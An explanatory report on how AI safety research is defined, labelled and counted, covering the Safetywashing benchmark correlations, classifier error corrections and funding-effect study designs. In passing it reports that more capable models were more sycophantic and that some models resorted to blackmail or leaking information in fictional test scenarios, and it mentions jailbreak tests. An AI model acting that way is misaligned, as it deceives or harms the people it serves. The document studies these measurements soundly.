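Research that makes AI both safer and more capable would be hard to label even with a classifier that made no errors in processing abstracts, because people define "safety research" in different ways. They may go by a paper's subject, its authors' goals, or what happens after publication, and these criteria can give the same paper different labels.

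### Three rules for labelling

Labelling by topic, as ETO mostly does, means checking a paper's subject against a list. A program can do this from an abstract. But topics such as interpretability are on the list because people expect them to make AI safer, and labelling papers this way doesn't test that expectation.

Papers can be labelled by the aims their authors state, which is roughly how Silva and Oduro's motivation gate works. This rule can separate two papers that use the same method for different reasons, but authors can change what they write to win funding. In the discussion under *Defining alignment research*, a commenter objects to definitions that depend on who the researcher is. Under such a definition, someone could read all of Chris Olah's interpretability work and still not know whether Olah does alignment research. Judging only a paper's text avoids that problem, provided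 the authors describe their aims fully and honestly.

Labelling by effect means counting a paper as safety research if it makes AI less dangerous. This is closest to what most funders want and to Gan's definition of safety knowledge. But nobody can tell a paper's effect from its abstract, and the effect may take years to appear.

### Five papers under the three rules

The rules give different answers for some well-known work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) shows how to train AI systems on people's choices between short video clips. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines a mechanism that helps language models use earlier parts of a text. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues) describes training image classifiers on pictures altered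 to fool them. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests whether a model has knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) proposes a way to process long texts with less computation, and its abstract doesn't mention safety.

| Paper | Topic | Stated aim | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues: human feedback | Safety | Both | Both |
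| Olsson and colleagues: interpretability | Safety | Safety | Some capability; safety effect unmeasured |
| Madry and colleagues: adversarial robustness | Safety for ETO, reliability for Silva and Oduro | Safety | Probably safety |
| WMDP: dangerous-capability evaluation | Safety | Safety | Unknown |
| Gu and Dao: efficiency | Capability | Capability | Capability |

Four papers count as safety research when classified by topic under a broad definition. When classified by effect, one paper is probably safety research and another clearly belongs to both the safety and capability classes. The evidence for these effects varies widely.

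**Human feedback.** Christiano and colleagues gave both a capability reason and a safety reason for learning goals from people. It could extend machine learning to tasks whose goals are hard to specify, and it could address the worry that AI systems will pursue the wrong objectives. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) later applied the approach to OpenAI's GPT-3. People wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its predictions as a reward.

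The resulting model, InstructGPT, made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it should have used only the supplied text (21 percent against 41 percent). It also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of bias. It was also much more useful. People preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The training lowered scores on some standard language tests, but Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this loss, which they call an "alignment tax". Whether human feedback improved capability therefore depends partly on whether capability means usefulness or test scores.

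The wider effects are harder to establish. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter attributes most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback and compares ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in capability research. Another participant thinks training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well and estimates that withholding ChatGPT would have slowed progress towards general AI by one to four weeks. These are informed guesses, and they differ mainly over what would have happened without the research.

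**Interpretability.** Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads to understand language models and make them safer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, uses induction heads as a case study. An induction head is a part of a model that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the head makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. An earlier part of the model marks each word with information about the word before it. The induction head then finds the word marked "Ada", which is "Lovelace", and copies it.

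Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this kind of task to improve state space models. These models keep a running summary of a text instead of comparing every word with every other, so they need less computation to process long texts. Two existing designs scored 36 and 7 percent on an induction task, where random guessing would score 5 percent. Fu and colleagues designed a layer called H3 to supply the missing abilities, and it scored 100 percent. It also predicted ordinary text nearly as well as a standard transformer. Gu and Dao then used induction heads as one of two test problems that motivated Mamba, which generated text five times as fast as comparable transformers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models built largely from layers of Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion parameters.

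Research with a safety aim influenced the design of more efficient models, but probably not decisively. Fu and colleagues also used a similar memory task that they credit to other work. Their best model combined H3 with two ordinary attention layers and reached a perplexity of 19.6 (lower is better). A rival state space design with two attention layers reached 19.8, so most of the H3 model's advantage over older designs came from the attention layers. Mamba kept part of H3's overall structure but, according to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), replaced H3's fixed way of selecting information with one that depends on the input.

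**Robustness and dangerous knowledge.** The evidence for the other two safety papers is indirect. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested 63 image classifiers trained to resist attack. The more accurate ones tended to be less resistant to projected gradient descent, the attack associated with Madry's paper. This suggests that making classifiers more accurate doesn't automatically make them more resistant to this attack, but it doesn't show that Madry's paper made any deployed system safer. WMDP can help developers remove dangerous knowledge from a model and check that it is gone. Someone could also use it to train a model to know more, and its net effect is unknown.

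Labels based on a paper's effect also change over time. The induction heads paper had no visible influence on model design in mid-2022 but had some by the end of the year. An economist using this rule could not confidently label the most recent papers, which are the ones that matter for judging a new policy.

### How *Safetywashing* compared safety with capability

Ren and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, made the main attempt to measure how far safety and capability overlap. They examined benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to show that a method works, rather than labelling papers. If models do better on a "safety" benchmark whenever they become more capable, a higher score is weak evidence of progress on safety itself. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

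They first needed a single measure of capability. They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used **principal component analysis**, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between models:

capability score = sum over tests of (test's weight × model's rescaled score)

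With only two tests whose scores tend to rise together, each test would have a weight of about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on one test and half a standard deviation above on the other would score 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.5, or about 1.06. In the real data, a single score calculated this way captured 71 percent of the variation between chat models.

Ren and colleagues next ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They scored every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model.

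| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions, also used for scalable oversight | 0.78 |
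| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests despite attempts to get round safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
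| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68. Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 0.40 as low, and conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks closely track capability. Results were similar when they compared the benchmarks with the computing power used to train each model.

A benchmark's topic was a poor guide to its correlation. ANLI and the jailbreak tests all come under adversarial robustness, but ANLI, a language test built from examples that had fooled earlier models, had a correlation of 0.82, while the jailbreak tests had negative correlations. In BBQ, a bias benchmark, the half of the questions with enough information to answer them had a correlation of 0.77, and the ambiguous half had one of −0.37. BBQ included the answerable questions mainly for contrast, but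 Google DeepMind reported results on them as a measure of safety.

Even the formula for scoring a benchmark can decide the result. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, for which lower is better. In the form Ren and colleagues analyse, it is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of (accuracy × (1 − accuracy)) at each confidence level

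The Brier score, on which lower is better, depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time scores 0.24, while one that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09, though both are perfectly calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

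These correlations don't directly measure the effect of a particular method. People usually prefer larger models, yet they preferred InstructGPT to a model more than a hundred times its size. Researchers can allow for capability by testing the same model before and after applying a method. Ren and colleagues reply that such conventions tend to break down once a benchmark becomes popular, and they prefer tests that don't reward general capability. They also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark with random scores would have a correlation near zero.

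The low correlations are also uncertain. If the 26 models were a random sample, the correlation of 0.29 for CrowS-Pairs would be compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6. The true value for ETHICS, measured at 0.82, would still be at least 0.6.

### Checks from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole study on newer models, but later work has examined parts of the question. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models would use dangerous capabilities, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its LMArena rating. It used that rating as a measure of general capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had tested the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, as a measure of alignment.

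*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents, and used two knowledge tests to represent capability. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Scores that averaged performance on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with one of the knowledge tests. The correlation was 0.16 for scores that counted only how often a model recognised safe records as safe.

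The results also show that small samples can be misleading. Two of the benchmarks appeared to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A separate test examined whether models would resort to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios. In the initial set, more capable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44. Adding newer models weakened the correlation to −0.16, though the change could be due to chance.

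A weak model can look safe simply because it fails at the task. On AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, a failed attempt earns the same credit as a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models on science questions, had the best safety score. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that evaluators have mostly equated safety with refusing harmful questions, although newer work also considers whether the answer is helpful.

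Even safety benchmarks that don't track capability measure different things. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data to choose such benchmarks. Many of these had little correlation with one another, apart from the three jailbreak tests. Wang and colleagues also found that three agent benchmarks ranked the same models differently. A project could therefore improve safety on one measure without changing it on another.

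### The case against a two-way label

Some people conclude that sorting research into safety and capability is meaningless. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People use the label to learn whether a piece of research makes AI safer or just more powerful.
2. Making AI safe includes making it do what its users want, and users want it to be capable.
3. Methods developed for one purpose often serve the other.
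4. Whether an advance makes the world safer depends on who uses it and what they build with it.
5. The paper itself therefore has no property that the label could report.

*Alignment and capabilities* uses chess to show how safety and capability overlap. A programmer wants a chess program to win, so a program that plays better is both more capable and more closely aligned with the programmer's intentions. The piece also notes that debate, a safety proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, improved the accuracy of image classification. *When is AI safety research harmful?* points out that teaching AI what people value may require it to have a deep understanding of human psychology, which would be a large gain in capability. In the discussion under *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned*, one commenter notes that learning from less data looks like capability research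 but could make it easier to teach an AI system human values.

The chess example shows that safety and capability overlap, but they are not the same, since more capable models were also more sycophantic and knew more about weapons. A few examples also don't show how often research serves both purposes. The overlap could be large, because the two clearest cases here are about interpretability and alignment training, which together make up 48 percent of the safety papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker. However, many of those papers may have no effect on capability.

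The point about who uses an advance is a strong objection to labelling papers by effect, but not to labelling them by topic. A librarian can shelve a chemistry book without knowing whether its next reader will make fertiliser or explosives. Likewise, an elasticity based on topic can show whether money changes what researchers study. It can't show whether the money made AI safer, so the objection holds against anyone who uses it for that purpose.

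### Alternatives to a yes or no

A graded score, like the Tracker's seven-point scale, would let a paper count as partly about safety. But a score in the middle could mean a lot of both safety and capability or not much of either. Separate scores for safety and capability would solve that, but they would be harder to assign. Even with only three levels, agreement between Silva and Oduro's two models at the motivation gate had a kappa of 0.46. Researchers would need several people to score a sample of papers, including many from the middle of the scale, to find out whether the scores are consistent.

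Another option is to ask two yes-or-no questions about each paper, one for safety and one for capability, and allow both answers to be yes. If a field has 2,000 papers, of which 40 are only about safety, 60 serve both purposes and 1,900 are only about capability, safety's share is 5 percent with the mixed papers and 2 percent without them. Researchers would need a separate definition and hand-labelled examples for capability. They would also have to measure error rates for both questions and decide how to count papers that serve both purposes.

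A separate class for mixed work, like the grey class for car patents, requires only one choice per paper. It also shows how much an elasticity depends on mixed papers. Suppose funding rises by 50 percent, papers only about safety go from 40 to 60, and mixed papers go from 60 to 180. The elasticity of safety output is 1.0 without the mixed papers and 2.2 with them. Publishing both figures would be more honest than choosing one. However, labellers have to agree on two boundaries instead of one, and cautious labellers may label so many papers as mixed that the two figures are too far apart to be useful.

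The most direct approach is to measure how much a method improves safety beyond what its effect on capability would predict. Ren and colleagues call improvements of this kind differential progress. One simple way to estimate it would be

extra safety gain = safety gain − (usual safety gain per unit of capability × capability gain)

If models usually gain 5 points on a safety test for each unit of capability, and a method adds 8 points along with one unit of capability, the extra gain is 3 points. Getting these numbers requires running each method on several models and choosing which safety tests to trust, which is far more work than reading an abstract. This measurement is also impossible for much of the field. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, and that topic accounts for 28 percent of the Tracker's safety papers and 35 percent of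 Silva and Oduro's. The measurement also wouldn't have detected the influence of induction heads on Mamba, because the original induction heads paper didn't propose a method for building models.

The mixed class is probably the most practical of these options for classifying thousands of papers. Researchers could measure extra safety gains for a small random sample of the papers that propose a testable method, and check whether those labelled as safety improve safety more than the rest.

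## How labelling errors distort a share and an elasticity

A class for mixed papers would give a classifier better options, but the classifier would still mislabel some papers. Because safety papers are rare, mislabelling even a few of the other papers as safety can distort the measured share, but researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates.

### From the observed share to the true share

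Every paper with a safety label is either a safety paper that the classifier found or another paper that it mislabelled. The share of papers with the label is therefore

observed share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the earlier example of 100 papers, the observed share was 12 percent, recall was 80 percent and the false-positive rate was 4.4 percent. The formula gives (0.12 − 0.044) / (0.80 − 0.044), or 10 percent, which matches the expert's count.

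Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a language model, correcting GPT-5.4's judgements of whether items from different peer reviews were similar. The error rates came from 164 pairs of items, and the correction assumed they held for all 65,704 pairs in the study.

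### What Georgetown's error rates imply

ETO doesn't publish a false-positive rate for its safety classifier, but its other figures imply one. The classifier has a recall of 79.8 percent and a precision of 73.1 percent, so for every 100 safety articles, it finds about 80 and wrongly labels about 29 other articles as safety. About 31 percent of the validation articles were about safety, or 100 for every 224 others, so the false-positive rate was about 13 percent (29 in 224).

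That rate can't hold for the whole corpus. If 2 percent of AI articles were about safety, the classifier would give the safety label to

0.02 × 0.798 + 0.98 × 0.131 ≈ 0.14

or 14 percent of them, seven times the share that ETO first reported. Putting the reported 2 percent into the correction formula gives a true share of about −17 percent. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the estimate turns negative whenever the observed share is below the false-positive rate. Researchers sometimes replace a negative estimate with zero, but here it shows that the error rate came from the wrong mix of articles.

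ETO had gathered articles that were potentially related to safety, so its staff probably rejected many that were close to the topic. Most AI articles are easier to rule out. For example, the classifier is unlikely to label a paper on forecasting electricity demand as safety research.

The false-positive rate in the corpus can't be much above 2 percent, because a higher rate would produce more safety labels than ETO reported even if no article were about safety. Below that ceiling, the true share still depends heavily on the rate. These calculations keep recall at 79.8 percent:

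| False-positive rate in the corpus | True share if the observed share is 2% | True share if the observed share is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 0% | 1.3% |

An observed share of 2 percent is correct if the false-positive rate is about 0.4 percent, because there are then as many false positives as missed safety articles. A lower rate makes the observed share too low, and a higher rate makes it too high.

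Recall may also differ in the corpus, because safety articles in medical or engineering journals may be harder to recognise than those from the safety workshops where ETO looked for examples. If recall were 50 percent and there were no false positives, an observed share of 2 percent would mean a true share of 4 percent.

### What a validation sample needs for a rare class

The validation sample has to be large and representative of the corpus. If ETO divided its 2,806 hand-labelled articles in the same proportions as the rest of its data, the validation set had about 420 articles, roughly 130 on safety and 290 on other subjects. That is enough for a reasonably good estimate of recall. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 73 to 87 percent, which would put the true share between 2.3 and 2.7 percent if there are no false positives.

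But 290 non-safety articles are far too few to measure a small false-positive rate. Even if the classifier had made no mistakes on a random sample of that size, the rate could still have been as high as 1 percent, enough to halve the estimated true share. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the classifier would have to label about 3,000 non-safety articles without a mistake.

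Medical researchers have the same difficulty with rare infections. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) tested the correction formula in simulations. When 1 percent of people had been infected and the test had a 1 percent false-positive rate, the 95 percent intervals contained the true share only 90 or 91 percent of the time. Replacing negative estimates with zero also made the average estimate too high when infections were rare and the test produced many false positives.

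A random sample of the corpus contains few safety papers, so it measures recall poorly. A better design divides the papers by their machine label and draws a random sample from each group. The group labelled safety shows how many labels are wrong, and the other group shows how many safety papers the classifier missed. The true share is then

true share = observed share × precision + (1 − observed share) × share of safety papers among the rest

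Estimating the last term takes the most hand labels. If the classifier labels 2 percent of papers as safety and 0.4 percent of the rest are really about safety, a random sample of 2,000 papers from the rest will contain only about eight that it missed.

### How constant errors shrink an elasticity

An elasticity depends only on growth, so missing a constant share of safety papers doesn't distort it. A classifier that finds 40 percent of safety papers in both years, with no false positives, measures their growth correctly. False positives can distort an elasticity even if their rate stays the same over time, because they come from the rest of the field and needn't grow in number when safety research does.

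Take a field with 100,000 papers, 2,000 of them on safety, and a classifier with 80 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate. It labels 1,600 real safety papers and 980 others, a total of 2,580. Funding for safety research then doubles, and so does the number of safety papers, while the other 98,000 papers stay the same. The classifier now labels 3,200 real safety papers and the same 980 others, a total of 4,180. The true elasticity of safety output is 1, but the measured elasticity is

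ln(4,180 / 2,580) / ln 2 = 0.483 / 0.693 ≈ 0.70

For a small change, with the rest of the field constant, the measured elasticity is the true one multiplied by the classifier's precision. In this example, precision rises from 62 to 77 percent as real safety papers become more common, so the elasticity measured over the whole change is between 62 and 77 percent of the true one. If ETO's classifier has a false-positive rate of 1 percent in the corpus and the observed share is 2 percent, its precision is about 51 percent. An elasticity measured with it over a small change would then be about half its true size.

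The number of false positives grows as the rest of the field grows. If the number of safety papers had stayed at 2,000 while other AI papers doubled, the classifier would have labelled 3,560 papers as safety, an apparent rise of 38 percent. False positives therefore pull the measured growth of safety research towards the growth of AI research as a whole, which makes a change in the direction of research harder to detect.

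Labelling errors distort the change in percentage points less. When safety papers double in the first example, the true share rises from 2.0 to 3.9 percent and the observed share from 2.6 to 4.1 percent, so the measured rise is 79 percent of the true one. That fraction is recall minus the false-positive rate, and it doesn't depend on how rare safety papers are.

### When errors respond to the incentive

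Once grants depend on a safety label, the error rates may change too. Relabelling would raise the false-positive rate, and new terms that an old classifier doesn't recognise would lower recall. The table shows what could happen to the same 100,000 papers when funding doubles:

| What else changes | Papers labelled safety afterwards | True elasticity | Measured elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers double | 4,180 | 1 | 0.70 |
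| Safety papers double, recall falls to 60% | 3,380 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Safety papers double, false-positive rate rises to 2% | 5,160 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Safety papers double, false-positive rate rises to 3% | 6,140 | 1 | 1.25 |
| No new safety papers, false-positive rate rises to 2% | 3,560 | 0 | 0.46 |

In the last row, one more non-safety paper in every hundred gets the safety label, and an economist would conclude that the funding had greatly increased safety research. In the third row, the measured elasticity is correct only because two errors cancel.

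*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) gives a general rule for studies that use a machine label as the outcome. Each false safety label gets an error score of +1, each missed safety paper −1 and each correct label 0. In a linear regression of the label on funding, the measured effect equals the true effect plus a bias, which is the effect of funding on the error score. A classifier's overall accuracy therefore can't show the size or sign of the bias.

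They also found that the choice of model and prompt could change the result. In one test, several GPT models sorted 10,000 bills from the US Congress by policy topic, and the estimated relationship between a bill's topic and its sponsor's party or ideology varied substantially. In another, models classified financial headlines as good or bad news for a company. The labels were associated with higher share returns under some combinations of model and prompt, and with lower returns under others.

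The correction formula doesn't help if economists measure the error rates once and reuse them. If they correct both years in the last row of the table using the original 1 percent false-positive rate, the corrected share rises from 2.0 to 3.2 percent although the true share hasn't moved. The correction also moves the measured elasticity further from the true value, from 0.46 to 0.70.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem when comparing two language models' answers to exam questions. A third model marked the answers, and on biology questions it told right answers from wrong ones much better for one of the two models than for the other. A correction that used the same error rates for both ranked the less accurate model higher, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler recommends measuring the marking model's error rates separately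 for each model being compared. For safety research, that means hand-labelling papers from before and after a funding change, and from funded and unfunded groups.

### Combining machine labels with hand labels

In newer methods, a machine labels every paper and people also label a small sample. Researchers use the sample to estimate the machine's average error, then subtract it from the result for the whole corpus.

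**Prediction-powered inference.** Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a version that works for averages, regressions and other statistics. For a safety share, it is

corrected share = machine share in the corpus − (machine share in the sample − hand-labelled share in the sample)

In the example, a typical random sample of 5,000 papers has 100 safety papers, but the machine labels 129 papers as safety. The machine's share is therefore 0.58 percentage points too high in the sample. Subtracting this error from the machine's share for the corpus gives a corrected share of 2.58 − 0.58 = 2.0 percent. This correction doesn't require estimates of recall or the false-positive rate.

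The method also gives a more precise answer than the correction formula. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved this for large samples. Applying their variance formulas to the example gives these 95 percent confidence intervals around the true 2 percent:

| Method, with 5,000 random hand labels | Interval (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±0.42 points |
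| Hand labels alone | ±0.39 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.34 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with tuned weight | ±0.28 points |

The correction formula does worse here than using the hand labels alone, because it uses them only to estimate error rates and ignores the safety share in the hand-labelled sample. The tuned version, PPI++, gives the machine labels a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how informative they are. The best weight here is about 0.59, which improves only moderately on the hand labels alone because nearly two-fifths of the machine's safety labels are wrong.

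According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), the original method assumes that the hand-labelled papers are a random sample of the corpus and that the classifier has all the information it needs for every paper. It also assumes that the classifier was trained on data other than those hand-labelled papers. If researchers reuse its training examples for the correction, which Song and colleagues call "double-dipping", its errors look too small and the confidence intervals come out too narrow.

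ETO's 2,806 labels couldn't serve as the correction sample, because ETO didn't draw them at random and used them to build the classifier. A language model that follows a prompt isn't trained on labels like these, but researchers who revise the prompt after seeing the model's mistakes should measure its errors on different papers. If hand labels are scarce, researchers can split them into several parts and test a classifier on each part after training it on the others.

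**Design-based supervised learning.** Random samples waste effort on a rare class, since most of the hand-labelled papers have nothing to do with safety. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, let researchers choose some kinds of paper more often than others. They need only know each paper's chance of selection and make sure that it is above zero. The method gives every paper a corrected label:

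corrected label = predicted label + (hand label − predicted label) / chance of selection

The second part applies only to papers labelled by hand. Suppose a paper had a 1 in 50 chance of being selected for hand labelling, its predicted label was 0, and a person decided that it was about safety. Its corrected label is 50, because the paper represents itself and 49 similar papers that nobody read. Individual corrected labels can look absurd, but their averages are right, and economists can use them as the outcome in a regression.

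In the example, labelling about 840 of the papers that the machine classed as safety and 4,160 of the rest would narrow the interval to ±0.21 points. A keyword search could narrow it further. If 5,000 of the remaining papers contained a safety keyword, and these included 320 of the 400 safety papers that the machine missed, sampling those 5,000 heavily as well would narrow the interval to about ±0.14 points.

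But if keywords exclude papers entirely, as Roytburg and Miller's filter did, those papers have no chance of selection, and the correction can't recover any safety research among them.

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 datasets. In one, a language model labelled misinformation with 78 percent accuracy. Confidence intervals based on its labels alone contained the true share in 0.6 percent of trials, and adding 100 hand labels raised that to 96 percent. The method requires accurate hand labels and a corpus that is complete before sampling begins, so it can't correct for papers that a database adds later.

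Ludwig and colleagues apply the same idea to linear regression. An economist would regress the machine's safety labels on funding across the corpus, regress the labelling errors on funding in a random hand-labelled sample, and subtract the second coefficient from the first. This removes the bias even if funding has changed the errors, provided the sample covers the relevant years and levels of funding. The choice of prompt also matters less, because the corrected estimates are all of the same quantity.

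In simulations that each used 5,000 congressional bills, 250 hand labels were enough to make the results reliably unbiased, and 125 gave similar results. Safety research would need many more labels because it is rarer. The bills fell into 20 topics, so an average topic made up 5 percent of them, whereas safety makes up about 2 percent of AI papers, or about five in a random sample of 250.

In the example, safety papers double from 2,000 to 4,000, and the true elasticity of safety's share is 0.97. With 5,000 random hand labels from before the change and another 5,000 from after it, PPI++ would estimate this elasticity to within about 0.24. If safety papers grew by only 10 percent, the same 10,000 labels would be too few to reliably distinguish the effect from zero.

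Some studies use the safety label as an explanatory variable, for example to test whether safety papers receive more citations than other papers. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, show that even a small share of wrong labels can bias such a study. In their simulation of 25,000 observations, only 1.2 percent of the labels were wrong, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval contained the true effect about 5 percent of the time. The intervals had the right width but were centred on the wrong value. A larger dataset with the same error rate makes this worse, because the intervals shrink around that value.

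One of their corrections uses a hand-labelled sample to estimate the share of all observations that are false positives, then shifts the interval accordingly. The sample can be much smaller than the full dataset. The formula assumes that errors are rare and unrelated to the other variables in the regression. The second assumption may fail if, for example, one of those variables is funding and funding has changed how authors write. Estimating the labels and the regression together handles more complicated cases, but researchers have to specify how the text, the labels and the outcome are related, and the result depends on getting that right.

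All of these methods assume the hand labels are correct, so they can't settle disagreements over what safety means. They also can't detect relabelling that misleads the human labellers as well as the classifier. For a study of funding, the labellers should therefore read the full text of each paper without knowing which papers the new money paid for.

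## Ways to estimate how funding and policy move AI research

Even with perfect labels, a rising safety share wouldn't show that funding or policy had caused the rise. To measure the effect of extra funding, economists have to estimate how many safety papers researchers would have written in the same years without it, because nobody can observe that number. In the opening example, assuming that the number of papers would have grown by 10 percent anyway cut the elasticity from 0.45 to 0.21.

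Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how funding or policy affects the amount of AI safety research. In other fields, economists estimate such effects by comparing researchers or companies that the funding or policy reached with otherwise similar ones that it didn't.

### What acknowledgements can show

The most obvious evidence is in the papers, because authors usually thank their funders. The AI Safety Research Tracker searched the full texts of about 2,300 safety papers for the names of safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

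Papers linked to an organisation or funder on the Tracker's list account for only 15 percent of the growth in safety papers between 2019 and 2026, which suggests that no single charity drove the field's growth. Of the 9 safety papers from 2019, 5 had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Linked papers increased 30-fold and unlinked ones 200-fold. The Tracker calls its count a lower bound and estimates that it missed around 10 percent of affiliations, which is too few to change this conclusion.

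The 120 papers and the 15 percent don't measure the effect of funding. Some of the 120 papers would have been written without Open Philanthropy's money, since charities tend to support people who already work on a subject. Some unlinked papers may exist only because their authors read funded ones. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) calls paper trails "very misleading" as a way to trace the wider effects of research grants.

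Funders can also overlap. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), requires grant holders to acknowledge both NSF and the programme's partners, Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. A paper that thanks Open Philanthropy may therefore have received mostly government money.

### Four designs

Economists use the word "treatment" for the change whose effect they want to measure. At least four research designs could work for AI safety:

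| Design | Treatment | Comparison group | Label needed | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded and rejected applicants | Winning a grant | Applicants who narrowly missed | A safety label for all of each applicant's papers | Applying may change what rejected applicants study |
| Researchers near to and far from a call | A funding call on one topic | Researchers whose earlier work is further from the topic | Each paper's similarity to the call | The topic may have been growing anyway |
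| Before and after | A law or sudden event | The earlier trend, or people the event didn't affect | Monthly or yearly counts with stable error rates | Other changes at the same time |
| Companies with different exposure | A regulation | Companies it barely affects | Safety and capability output for each company | Secrecy and relabelling |

### Funded and rejected applicants

Funders usually rank applications and fund them in order until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so later differences in their research probably come from the grant.

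The comparison should include everything the researchers publish, not only the papers that acknowledge a grant. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* examined research councils in Norway and Switzerland that offer both targeted grants, for particular topics, and open grants, for any topic. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus. But the full publication lists of researchers with targeted grants changed only gradually, and about as much as those of researchers with open grants. A study that counted only the acknowledged papers would have greatly overstated the change.

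Economists should also label the papers instead of assuming that a safety grant produces safety research. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024) used machine learning to sort over 1.2 million publications from more than 90,000 grants into research categories. It found that 70 percent of the publications had at least one category that their grant did not. Merging similar categories lowered that share to 58 percent.

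A more serious problem is that rejected applicants may change direction too. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) examines targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. Applicants moved towards a call's topic more than comparable researchers who hadn't applied, but funded and rejected applicants moved at similar rates.

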